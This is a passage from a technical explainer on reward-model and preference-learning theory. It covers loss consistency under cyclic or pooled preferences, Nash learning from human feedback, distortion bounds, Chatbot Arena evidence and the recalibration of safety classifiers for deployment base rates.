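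These bounds assume that both responses in a pair are independent draws, so a response is sometimes paired with itself. With three equally likely responses, this happens in a third of pairs, and only two ninths of triples contain three different responses. The excess loss for the cycle, averaged over all draws, is therefore 0.038 instead of 0.057.

| | Cycle | Majority favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-odds | 2.08 | 2.94 |
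| Triangle-curl, I | 0.96 | 1.93 |
| Upper bound, I/24 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Actual excess loss | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Lower bound, δ²I/6 | 0.018 | 0.0008 |

The second example is further from the Bradley–Terry model than the cycle and has a larger excess loss. Its majority preferences are consistent, so checking a dataset for cycles would miss it. The table also shows that the lower bound becomes weak when raters nearly agree on a pair. With δ close to 0.05, the bound is just over one-sixtieth of the true value.

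Dong and colleagues prove a similar lower bound that gives each triangle its own weight, so one lopsided pair does not weaken the bound everywhere. But it covers only scores whose predicted split on each pair is no further from 50–50 than the raters' split. The minimiser in the second example breaks this condition, because it gives B a 61 per cent chance against A when raters are split 45 to 55.

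### Why other convex losses fail too

Older work on search engines and other ranking systems gives reasons to doubt that a better loss would recover the majority order. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, studied a target that adds a penalty for every preference that the scores put in the wrong order. When each label is a single comparison, this target is the same as the misranking loss except in how it treats ties.

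Finding scores that minimise this target is provably NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. When preferences contain many overlapping cycles, every order of the responses violates some preferences, and the best compromise may be any one of the possible orders (about 3.6 million for ten responses).

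If, as most computer scientists believe, there is no fast way to find the best order, the result implies that no convex loss is Fisher consistent for this target. Computers can minimise most convex functions quickly to any accuracy, and the minimiser of a consistent loss would reveal the best order, so a consistent convex loss would provide a fast solution. The argument depends on long lists, because three responses have only six possible orders, which are easy to check.

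Duchi and colleagues therefore also looked at preferences for which the best order is obvious. The margin of A over B is the share of all comparisons in which A beats B, minus the share in which B beats A. They call preferences low-noise if, whenever A leads B and B leads C, A's margin over C is at least the sum of the other two margins. Such preferences cannot contain a cycle, and the direct comparison between A and C reinforces the evidence from the other two.

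Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) prove that every convex loss applied to score differences is inconsistent for some low-noise preferences. This includes the losses that Bartlett and colleagues showed to be consistent on a single pair. Requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences does not fix the problem.

The logistic loss can fail to rank the majority favourite first. In this example, the probabilities stay the same, but 15 per cent of comparisons are between A and B, 80 per cent between A and C, and 5 per cent between B and C. The margins are 1.5 percentage points for A over B, 4.5 for B over C, and 8 for A over C, which is more than the other two combined. Minimising the loss still gives B a score 0.23 higher than A's. The target depends on how many labels an order gets wrong, while the logistic loss also depends on how lopsided each pair is. The few comparisons between B and C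 are lopsided enough to put B first.

Cheng and Duchi (2026), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, rate each item by adding up its shares of its opponents' defeats. In the example with equal shares, A accounts for 92 per cent of B's defeats and 37 per cent of C's, so its rating is 1.28. B's rating is 1.13 and C's is 0.58. Cheng and Duchi prove that, for three or more items, no loss that takes one comparison at a time and is convex in the scores is Fisher consistent for the order of these ratings. The result does not rely on computational difficulty.

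### Combining comparisons before training

Cheng and Duchi also show how to get around their own result. Their method takes a batch of m comparisons for the same prompt and computes the ratings within that batch. It discards the batch if some item never lost, because that item's losses can't be divided into shares. It then trains the model to predict the ratings by minimising the squared error. They prove that this method is Fisher consistent as long as m is at least the number of items, which is the smallest batch in which every item can lose once.

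This works because squared error recovers averages, and the average of the batch ratings equals the rating in the population. Suppose B lost four comparisons in a batch. The probability that each defeat was to A is A's true share of B's defeats, so A's share in the batch is correct on average. The expected value of a loss function on single comparisons, by contrast, is a weighted sum of how often each result occurs, with no division of one frequency by another.

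Duchi and colleagues had proposed a more general version. They combine k labels for the same query, apply the loss to the combined result, average over all groups of k labels, and let k grow with the dataset. Combining labels turns comparisons into fuller information, such as a relevance score for each item. The method then replaces the NP-hard target, which remains as hard as before, with one for which consistent convex losses exist, such as a standard measure of search quality that penalises mistakes near the top of the list most.

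*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests a simpler change for reward models. When several raters have labelled a pair, the developer replaces their labels with a single one for the majority's choice and trains with the logistic loss as before. If every pair has such a label, the scores follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. A response that beats all others therefore always comes first. However, a majority of 51 per cent counts as much as one of 95 per cent, so the scores no longer carry any information about preference probabilities.

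The right order in the example with a majority favourite thus depends on the target:

| Target | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents beaten | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Average win rate | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.25 | B |
| Share in opponents' defeats | 1.28 | 1.13 | 0.58 | A |

With equal comparison shares, the ordinary logistic loss is Fisher consistent for the order of average win rates but not for the other two orders. The impossibility theorems do not concern the average win rate, so they do not conflict with the result of Siththaranjan and colleagues. A developer who says that a reward model "fails to learn the preferences" in this example is assuming that A should come first.

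Whether a loss is consistent depends on the structure of the data as much as on the target. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization* (Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier, 2012) studies systems that rank possible tags for an item, such as topics for a news story. The target is the number of pairs in which an irrelevant tag ranks above a relevant one. Earlier work had shown that common convex losses on pairs of tags are inconsistent for this target, but the paper proves that an ordinary logistic loss on each tag separately is consistent.

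Cycles can't occur here. The probability that only the first tag is relevant, minus the probability that only the second is, equals the difference between their individual probabilities of being relevant, because stories for which both tags are relevant cancel out. The paper also covers the case where some stories count more than others, and the same cancellation holds with weighted probabilities. A single number therefore determines each tag's place in the ranking, whereas comparisons between responses don't guarantee that such a number exists.

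### Predicting pairs instead of scoring responses

Some researchers replace the single score with a preference model, a network that takes in a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a rater prefers the first. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes fitting such a model by maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising the logistic loss with a separate prediction for each pair. The consistency theorem of Wills and colleagues then applies directly, and the cycle causes no difficulty.

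A preference model can still have a compact form. The General Preference Model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on, gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. A fixed formula combines two lists into a predicted log-odds, and swapping the responses reverses the sign of the log-odds. In a simple case, each response is an arrow in a plane, and the log-odds is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from one to the other. Three arrows of length 0.895, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the 2/3 cycle.

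Without scores, however, reinforcement learning has nothing to maximise, and a cycle has no best response. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed, replaces maximisation with a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and each is trained to give the response that raters would prefer. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes the first model's payoff as π₁ᵀPπ₂, where P is the table of preference probabilities and π₁ and π₂ list how often each model produces each response. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, at which neither model can increase its payoff by changing its responses.

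In the 2/3 cycle, the equilibrium is to produce each response a third of the time. Every response then wins half its comparisons against the mixture, so no other strategy does better against it. In the example with a majority favourite, the equilibrium is to produce A every time, whereas a reward model would score B higher. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes several responses if and only if no single response beats all the others by majority. They regard mixing as an advantage because it keeps some responses that only a minority prefers.

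An equilibrium can also favour a response that does not have the highest average win rate. Suppose raters prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time, B to C 60 per cent, and C to A 60 per cent. A has the highest average win rate, at 65 per cent, but the equilibrium produces C two thirds of the time and A only one sixth. C appears so often because it beats A, which would otherwise dominate because of its large margin over B. Someone who wants responses that people usually like more than the alternatives might reasonably prefer A, the response the reward model scores highest.

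Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, point out that existing algorithms for finding the equilibrium usually add a penalty to the game, which biases the result. They prove that optimistic multiplicative weights update converges to the original equilibrium without a penalty, provided that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The 2/3 cycle meets this condition, but the example with a majority favourite does not, because its only equilibrium gives B and C zero probability.

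*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) changes the game so that the players move one after the other instead of at the same time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* replaces the game with a process that repeatedly samples a new response, favouring those that raters prefer to the current one.

### Departures in real preference data

How much this matters depends on how far actual preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that if at least three raters rank the responses according to a certain random model, the probability of a majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But this result assumes random rankings, and raters who judge real answers have reasons to agree.

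The largest measurement comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models. For each pair of models, the study compared their direct results with the results implied by how each did against shared opponents. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for each unit of implied log-odds, close to the 1 that Bradley–Terry predicts.

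Votes between related models favoured the higher-scored model more than the scores implied. The log-odds of its winning were 1.37 times the implied value for versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. The effect was in the same direction in a smaller set of votes from 2025.

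Bakshi and colleagues favour an explanation similar to the example of B and its flawed copy. When two answers are nearly alike, people judge them on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than you would expect from its general appeal. Cycles seem to play little part, since models that can represent them predicted new votes hardly any better than plain scores did.

These departures are also much smaller than those in the examples. For the two Llama models, the log-odds around a triangle with a shared opponent sum to about 0.19 on average, compared with 2.08 in the cycle. If raters compared three such models equally often, using a single score would add at most about 0.0005 nats per pair to the loss. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, the order of the leaderboard barely changed.

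*Ranking Unraveled* (2024), which also used Chatbot Arena data, reports a less reassuring figure. It examined triples in which one model beat a second by majority and the second beat a third. A Bradley–Terry ranking kept all three in that order in only 77.29 per cent of cases. The other 23 per cent is not a rate of cycles. A pair with few votes can easily have the wrong majority by chance, and a ranking that overrules that majority may well be correct.

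Language models' own choices, which some developers use in place of human labels, appear less orderly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether a language model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C at least as strongly as it holds either of the first two preferences. The Bradley–Terry model requires this, and the example with a majority favourite violates it. Every language model tested violated it significantly on every dataset.

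Chatbot Arena scores whole language models, averaging over many prompts, while a reward model scores individual responses to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues therefore offer only a hypothesis about reward models. One reason to take it seriously is that developers often train reward models on pairs of responses from a single language model, and these responses are closer to copies of each other than any two models on the leaderboard are. Dong and colleagues fit scores to individual items, such as jokes and types of sushi, and found that inconsistent preferences did more harm as the model's embedding distinguished more items. A direct test on responses to a single prompt would need many raters for each pair, and Wills and colleagues leave a method for estimating triangle-curl from data to future work.

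## Labels pooled from raters who disagree

Pooled preferences can depart from the Bradley–Terry model even when every rater follows it exactly. Developers often pool labels without recording who gave them, so the preference probability for a pair becomes an average over everyone who might have labelled it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that a mixture of different Bradley–Terry models is not, in general, a Bradley–Terry model. The reward model's scores then follow the average win rate, if the two responses in each pair are independent draws from one distribution. A developer who wants to serve the whole population might instead prefer to target average utility, the mean over all raters of how good a response is for each of them.

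Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer response a to response b by 1 unit of utility, and the other 40 per cent prefer b by 3 units. On average, b is better by 0.6 units. If every rater always picks the response they prefer, a wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.41 above b. This order is wrong for the same reason as in the earlier example of the four people.

Suppose that each rater chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. Those who prefer a by 1 unit pick it 73 per cent of the time, and those who prefer b by 3 units pick it 95 per cent of the time. Response a now wins 46 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks b first. This order is correct, but the model gives b a lead of 0.17 instead of 0.6.

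### Why errors carry information

Noise helps because raters make more mistakes when they care less. The 60 per cent who mildly prefer option *a* vote for *b* by mistake more than a quarter of the time, while the 40 per cent who strongly prefer *b* vote for *a* by mistake one time in twenty. Without noise, the vote totals would not reflect how strongly raters feel.

If the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the utility gap, pooling would do no harm, because the average probability would depend only on the average gap. The function σ is almost linear near zero but flattens out for larger gaps, so pooled labels work best when every gap is small compared with the noise. With gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 in place of 1 and 3, the reward model scores b 0.059 above a, close to the true difference of 0.060. With gaps of 2 and 6, a wins 53 per cent of the comparisons and again ranks first.

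Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving the noise, so a developer who hired more careful raters could turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. But with noisy raters, the developer needs more labels to tell which option wins more often. With gaps of 0.1 and 0.3, *a* wins 48.5 per cent of the comparisons, and it takes more than 4,000 labels to distinguish that from an even split with 95 per cent confidence.

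This reasoning also assumes that all raters are equally noisy. Someone who picks b 95 per cent of the time may care three times as much as someone who picks a 73 per cent of the time, or may just read more carefully. (Raters can also misjudge what is good for them, which is a separate problem.)

Even with equal noise, labels can't always determine which response is better on average. In a second population, 10 per cent of raters prefer a by 5 units and 90 per cent prefer b by 0.41 units. Response a wins 45.8 per cent of the comparisons, the same as in the first population with noise, but here it is better on average by 0.13 units. Anonymous labels look the same in both populations, so any method that always picks a response based on them will be wrong in one of the populations.

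Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this impossibility for raters who choose without error, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous relationship between utility gaps and choice probabilities. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), name one exception, a straight-line relationship. A straight line would eventually give probabilities below 0 or above 1, so the exception can apply only if utility gaps are limited in size.

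### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between raters as one case of hidden context, which is any information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is hidden context if the developer discards it. The day of the week is also hidden context if it affects people's choices, and so are the raters' instructions if they differed between raters.

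The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to favour answers that omit it, although the students who need the grant would gain far more from reading about it than the others would lose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues split each rater's utility for a response into the population average and a personal deviation. A reward model still ranks responses by average utility if the deviations for all responses are independent draws from one distribution and small differences between them are possible. A response with a higher average is then more likely to be preferred over any given alternative, so its average win rate is higher too. Raters who share one reward function and choose with Bradley–Terry noise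 are a special case in which the noise is the deviation.

Differences in taste usually break the condition. Someone who likes one long answer tends to like others, so the deviations are not independent. Opinions also vary more about answers on divisive subjects than about recipes, so the deviations don't all come from one distribution.

When raters choose without error, each rater's choices follow a ranking of all the responses, and a response's average win rate is the mean of its percentile positions in those rankings. A rater's favourite therefore gets the same credit whether the rater finds it slightly better or much better than the runner-up.

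Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which each option is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. Every option's average utility therefore equals its number, and the best option is 1. But option 1 wins only 55 per cent of the time on average, the same as option 0.45, while options just below 0.8 win about 90 per cent of the time. An ordinary reward model learned scores that closely matched the win rates.

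### Detecting disagreement in mixed data

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a way to detect hidden context. The model gives each response a distribution of possible utilities instead of one score. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, and if a rater chose response a over response b the loss is

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)),

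where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A second version divides the range of utility into evenly spaced values and gives each value a probability.

The statistic r² summarises the result. It is the variance of the mean utilities across responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response. It is near 1 when the response explains nearly all the variation in utility, and falls as hidden context explains more of it.

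The researchers tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which the hidden context is known. Each example is a conversation with two possible final replies. Raters were instructed to pick the more helpful and honest reply for half the comparisons and the more harmless one for the other half. The researchers trained models on each half and on the combined data, which didn't include the instructions behind each label.

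| Training labels | r², normal version | r², evenly spaced version | Helpfulness accuracy, ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 68.2% |

The combined data had the lowest r² in both versions, so the method detected the conflict between the two sets of instructions. But the two versions give quite different values for the same data, so r² is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute measure of disagreement.

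On adversarial prompts, an ordinary reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels was more likely to prefer unsafe answers than one trained on harmlessness labels alone. Ranking responses by a value near the bottom of their fitted score distributions reduced this problem with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

The impossibility result still applies to distributional preference learning. With only two responses, the labels determine only the ratio of the difference in mean utility to the combined spread. A small difference with little disagreement can therefore fit the labels as well as a large difference with a lot of disagreement. The loss also treats the utilities of the two responses as independent draws, although the same person judges both.

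### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

Average utility does not depend on which responses a developer shows to raters, but the average win rate does. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally large groups of raters, who choose with Bradley–Terry noise:

| Response | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
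| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Y has the highest average utility and wins 50.2 per cent of its comparisons with X. Against Z, however, X wins 57.5 per cent of the time and Y only 52.0 per cent, so comparisons with Z help X more than they help Y.

If X and Y each make up 49 per cent of the responses that raters see and Z 2 per cent, the reward model ranks Y first. If Z's share rises to 4 per cent and X and Y have 48 per cent each, it ranks X first. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and the labels are unlimited. The win rates of X and Y are almost equal at these shares, but when all three responses appear equally often, X leads by 1.7 percentage points. Doubling the noise would put Y ahead again, by 0.9 points, for the same reason that noise helped in the opening example.

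To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car, with four answers ranging from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from the share of each group that gave each answer, then calculated what a reward model would learn from comparisons between the answers.

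With equal sampling, the third answer on the scale had the highest average win rate, although each group ranked it second or third. The fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. Shifting 20 per cent of the sampling from some answers to others changed the winner.

Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the sampling could alter the ranking for 306 questions, or 20 per cent, and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23 per cent of the sampling was enough. These figures assume that a survey answer is a noisy choice of the option with the highest utility, and that everyone in a political group has the same utilities. They show that rankings are often sensitive to sampling under realistic patterns of disagreement, but they do not measure how often real reward models go wrong.

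Near-duplicate responses are a common source of uneven sampling. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. If small changes in a response cause only small changes in preferences, adding a near-copy hardly affects the scores. The developer still has to choose how to measure the distance between responses, and that choice can affect the ranking.

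### Learning more about the raters

The impossibility result applies to anonymous labels, so one remedy is to record which labels came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues propose collecting labels in pairs, with one rater judging both comparisons. The developer trains a second model to predict how often the same person would make both choices, uses it to estimate how much utility gaps vary between raters, and then corrects the loss for that variation.

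The correction is only approximate. In the opening example with noise, it would increase b's lead from 0.17 to 0.32, but the true lead is 0.6.

A developer who can get a label from every type of rater on every pair can recover the average utility gap exactly. Suppose six of ten equally common types prefer a by 1 unit and the other four prefer b by 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each type's odds of choosing a are e raised to its utility gap, a's utility minus b's. The odds that all ten choose a rather than all choosing b are the product of the individual odds, so the log-odds are the sum of the gaps, 6 × 1 − 4 × 3 = −6. Dividing by ten gives the average gap, −0.6.

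Shirali and colleagues turn this into a Fisher consistent loss by applying the logistic loss only to unanimous pairs and multiplying the score difference by the number of types. But the method discards every set of labels that isn't unanimous, and the ten types in this example agree only about 3 times in 10,000.

Shirali and colleagues considered losses that train a language model directly on preferences and depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models give them. They proved that with more than three types of rater, every such loss that is consistent for average utility must ignore pairs on which the types disagree. A method that uses those pairs must therefore give up either consistency or this kind of direct training.

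One experiment simulated three types of rater with different preferences about length and trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on their labels. An ordinary reward model matched the average utility on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, and one trained only on unanimous labels matched it on 93.9 per cent. For models trained directly on preferences, the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 per cent. But the researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the results don't account for the data that would be lost by discarding pairs on which raters disagree.

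Shirali and colleagues suggest the more practical approach of fitting a separate reward model to each type of rater, averaging the models' scores and using the averages to relabel the data. This uses every label and is consistent if the developer knows each rater's type, but it requires training and storing several models. Averaging the scores also relies on all types making equally noisy choices, because each model measures utility relative to the noise in its own type's choices.

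Other remedies need less information about each person. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the mix of rater types, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on a response's features. Asking raters to choose the best of three responses can also help, under certain assumptions. So can recording how long raters take to decide, since response times can reflect how strong a preference is.

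### How much average utility is lost

A method that can't always find the response with the highest average utility might still usually find a good one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure the worst case with a quantity called distortion. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that a language model could achieve by the average utility that it does achieve under the method. Distortion is the largest value of this ratio across populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half the highest possible average utility.

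The assumptions are that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a rater picks a response that is better by d with probability σ(βd). β measures how reliably raters pick the response they prefer. If they choose a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1 per cent of comparisons, β is about 4.6.

When each rater gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

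which is 2.34 when β is 4.6. This factor comes from the curve in σ. Per unit of utility, a very small gap shifts the choice probability 2.34 times as much as the largest possible gap does, so many weak preferences can cancel out a few strong ones that matter more.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of raters get a utility of 1 from a special response and nothing from any other. The other 99 per cent get nothing from the special response and 0.0043 from every other. Raters then split evenly on every comparison, even though the special response has about 2.3 times the average utility of any other. If there are many responses, no method can use the labels to find the special one.

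Nash learning, the game between two language models, achieves the best possible guarantee. At equilibrium, the trained model wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility, so the factor of 2.34 applies only once. The proof for a reward model compares both the chosen response and the best response with a typical one, so the factor applies twice and the guarantee is its square, 5.5.

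| Method | Worst-case distortion | At β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one label per rater | At least the formula above | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning, with or without a limit on drift | Equal to the formula | 2.34 |
| Reward model, no limit on drift | At most the formula squared; at least about β when β is large | At most 5.5 |

Gölz and colleagues prove that a reward model's distortion can grow exponentially with β under a limit on drift, which works like the usual penalty. The following example uses their construction.

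Suppose a prompt has three responses, one excellent, one fair and one niche. For 96 per cent of raters, the responses have utilities of 1, 0.22 and 0, respectively. The remaining 4 per cent get a utility of 1 from the niche response and 0 from the other two. Averaged across all raters, the utilities are 0.96, 0.21 and 0.04.

Suppose raters see the excellent response a thousand times as often as either of the others. The scores of the fair and niche responses then depend almost entirely on how often each beats the excellent one. The fair response wins 4.6 per cent of those comparisons, and the niche response wins 4.9 per cent because the minority nearly always chooses it. The reward model therefore scores the niche response higher than the fair one, even though raters would choose the fair one 70 per cent of the time in a direct comparison.

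This does no harm if the language model can learn to write the excellent response, which has the highest score. But if the model almost never writes that response at the start, and the limit on drift stops it from learning to, reinforcement learning makes the niche response more likely and the fair one less likely. Average utility then ends up about five times lower than it could have been. With β at 10, a much smaller minority and even more uneven sampling, it can end up 500 times lower.

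### A defence of the standard method

A year later, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (2026). (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They argue that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the language model writes before reinforcement learning. In the example, nearly every comparison includes the excellent response, but the language model hardly ever writes it.

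Oko and colleagues measure the mismatch with a number B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two distributions. They show that for a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion is proportional to βB, apart from logarithmic factors. If a response is a million times as common in comparisons as in the language model's own writing, B is about 14. That mismatch is large, but a factor of 14 is far smaller than an exponential one. If the two distributions are the same, distortion is at most a constant times β, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

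The two papers, which share an author, Nika Haghtalab, are compatible. Gölz and colleagues had pointed out that their exponential result requires a mismatch and left the matched case open. The reply also assumes that the developer clips the reward model's scores to keep them from becoming too extreme.

How developers collect comparisons determines which result matters in practice. In the procedure that Xiao and colleagues describe, the language model writes the pairs of responses that raters compare before reinforcement learning begins, so the distributions match. The distributions may differ greatly if a developer uses a public dataset of responses from other models.

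Matching the overall frequencies may not be enough if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws. Gölz and colleagues prove that a reward model's distortion then has no upper limit, whatever the value of β. They raise the same concern about the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

All these guarantees concern the population as a whole, so a group of users can do much worse than average. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to language models that are given each user's group memberships and can respond differently to different users. The method uses one label per person and achieves the optimal distortion bound for every group on a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap.

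The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, which were used to simulate one comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This problem is much easier than training a chatbot because there are only four options and the groups are known, but the result shows that some of the distortion comes from giving everyone the same response.

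### Whether average utility is the right target

Shirali and colleagues defend average utility by arguing that other ways of combining utilities can depend on arbitrary choices. Labels determine each rater's utilities only up to an added constant. Suppose one rater gives responses X and Y utilities of 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and the developer wants the response that is best for whoever is worse off. The two responses tie, but adding 5 to both of the second rater's utilities makes X the winner, and adding 5 to both of the first rater's instead makes Y the winner. Neither change affects any label. The average gives a tie in all three cases.

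Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of utilities avoid this problem, and they choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification. The proof covers rules that combine the raters' utilities for one response at a time, so it doesn't rule out the average win rate, which also depends on the other responses. They accept that the choice is social and political. A policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and some preferences may not come from a utility function.

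A common objection to average utility is that it ignores how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. Both have the same average, but the first has a higher product of utilities, known as Nash welfare. Someone who uses Nash welfare must justify a zero point for each person's utility, and the labels do not provide one.

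Averages also give more influence to people with extreme preferences. That helps low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". The average win rate limits this influence, because the most a rater can do for a response is move it from the bottom of their ranking to the top. But it lets raters gain by misreporting their preferences. Someone who wants A to beat B can vote for C over B, even if they prefer B.

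The average win rate also tends to favour responses that few people dislike. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one rater strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3 per cent of the time. They call this "mediocrity promotion", but a developer who can offer only one length might consider it a reasonable compromise.

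Xiao and colleagues judge methods by different standards. One is whether a response that wins a majority vote against every other response ranks first, regardless of how strong the preferences are. Others concern the range of responses a language model writes, including whether those responses fairly reflect the preferences of different groups. Xiao and colleagues find that the standard method fails this last test.

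Gölz and colleagues regard high average utility as "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population. Many alternatives to average utility would also need better data. If raters split evenly between two responses, one anonymous label from each person can't show whether everyone is indifferent or each half strongly objects to the response the other half chose.

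## Safety classifiers trained on harmful and harmless examples

A safety classifier scores each text separately, so it can't have the inconsistencies found in pairwise reward models. Each text has its own probability of being labeled harmful, which doesn't constrain the probability for any other text. With unlimited labels and an unlimited network, training can therefore match every probability exactly. But those probabilities describe the training data, and developers rarely train a classifier on the same mix of texts that it will later screen.

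### What cross-entropy recovers

Let h be the probability that the labelling process calls a given text harmful, and let p = σ(s) be the classifier's output when the text's score is s. The classifier's expected loss on the text, known as the cross-entropy, is

−h log p − (1 − h) log(1 − p).

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the score s is p − h, where p is the predicted probability of a harmful label and h is the actual probability. As with a pair of responses, the loss is smallest when p = h, so the ideal score is the log-odds of a harmful label.

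The labelling process includes the written policy, the people who apply it and any rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three in ten labellers would call a text harmful. The ideal output is 0.30 if each text gets one verdict from a random labeller, but 0.22 if the developer collects three verdicts and records the majority.

The output also estimates only the probability of a harmful label, not how bad a text is. Suppose a mild insult has a 40 per cent chance of a harmful label, while a technical question has a 4 per cent chance because it would only rarely help someone build a weapon. If they are harmful, letting the insult through does 1 unit of harm and letting the question through does 100. The ideal outputs are 0.40 and 0.04, but the expected harms are 0.4 and 4 units. A developer who knows how much harm each text would do can multiply the loss on each harmful example by that amount.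 The classifier then learns odds of 0.67 for the insult and 4.2 for the question, which ranks the question first.

### How the training mix changes the answer

Harmful texts are usually rare in ordinary use, so developers often collect roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is harmful are

(share of harmful texts / share of harmless texts) × (f₁ / f₀),

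where f₁ is how often this text occurs among harmful texts and f₀ is how often it occurs among harmless ones. The first factor is 1 in a balanced training set. If 1 per cent of texts are harmful in deployment, it is 1/99. The second factor cancels when one compares the two settings, which leaves a simple correction:

deployed odds = training odds × (deployed class odds / training class odds).

A classifier output of 0.9 means the odds that a text is harmful are 9 to 1 under the training distribution. In deployment, the odds are 99 times lower, so the same output means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 0.083. The correction subtracts log 99, or about 4.60, from every log-odds score, so it doesn't change the order of the texts. A text needs an uncorrected output of 0.99 to be as likely harmful as harmless in deployment.

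The cancellation assumes that f₁ and f₀ are the same in training and deployment, which means that harmful texts must have the same distribution in both settings, and so must harmless texts. Developers often break this assumption on purpose. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 40 per cent of harmful texts in both settings. To teach the classifier that killing weeds is fine, a developer adds harmless examples until the word appears in 20 per cent of the harmless training texts, though it appears in only 1 per cent of harmless texts in deployment. A classifier that relied on this word alone would learn to output 0.67 for texts containing it. The correction would reduce this to 0.02, but the true probability in deployment is 0.29.

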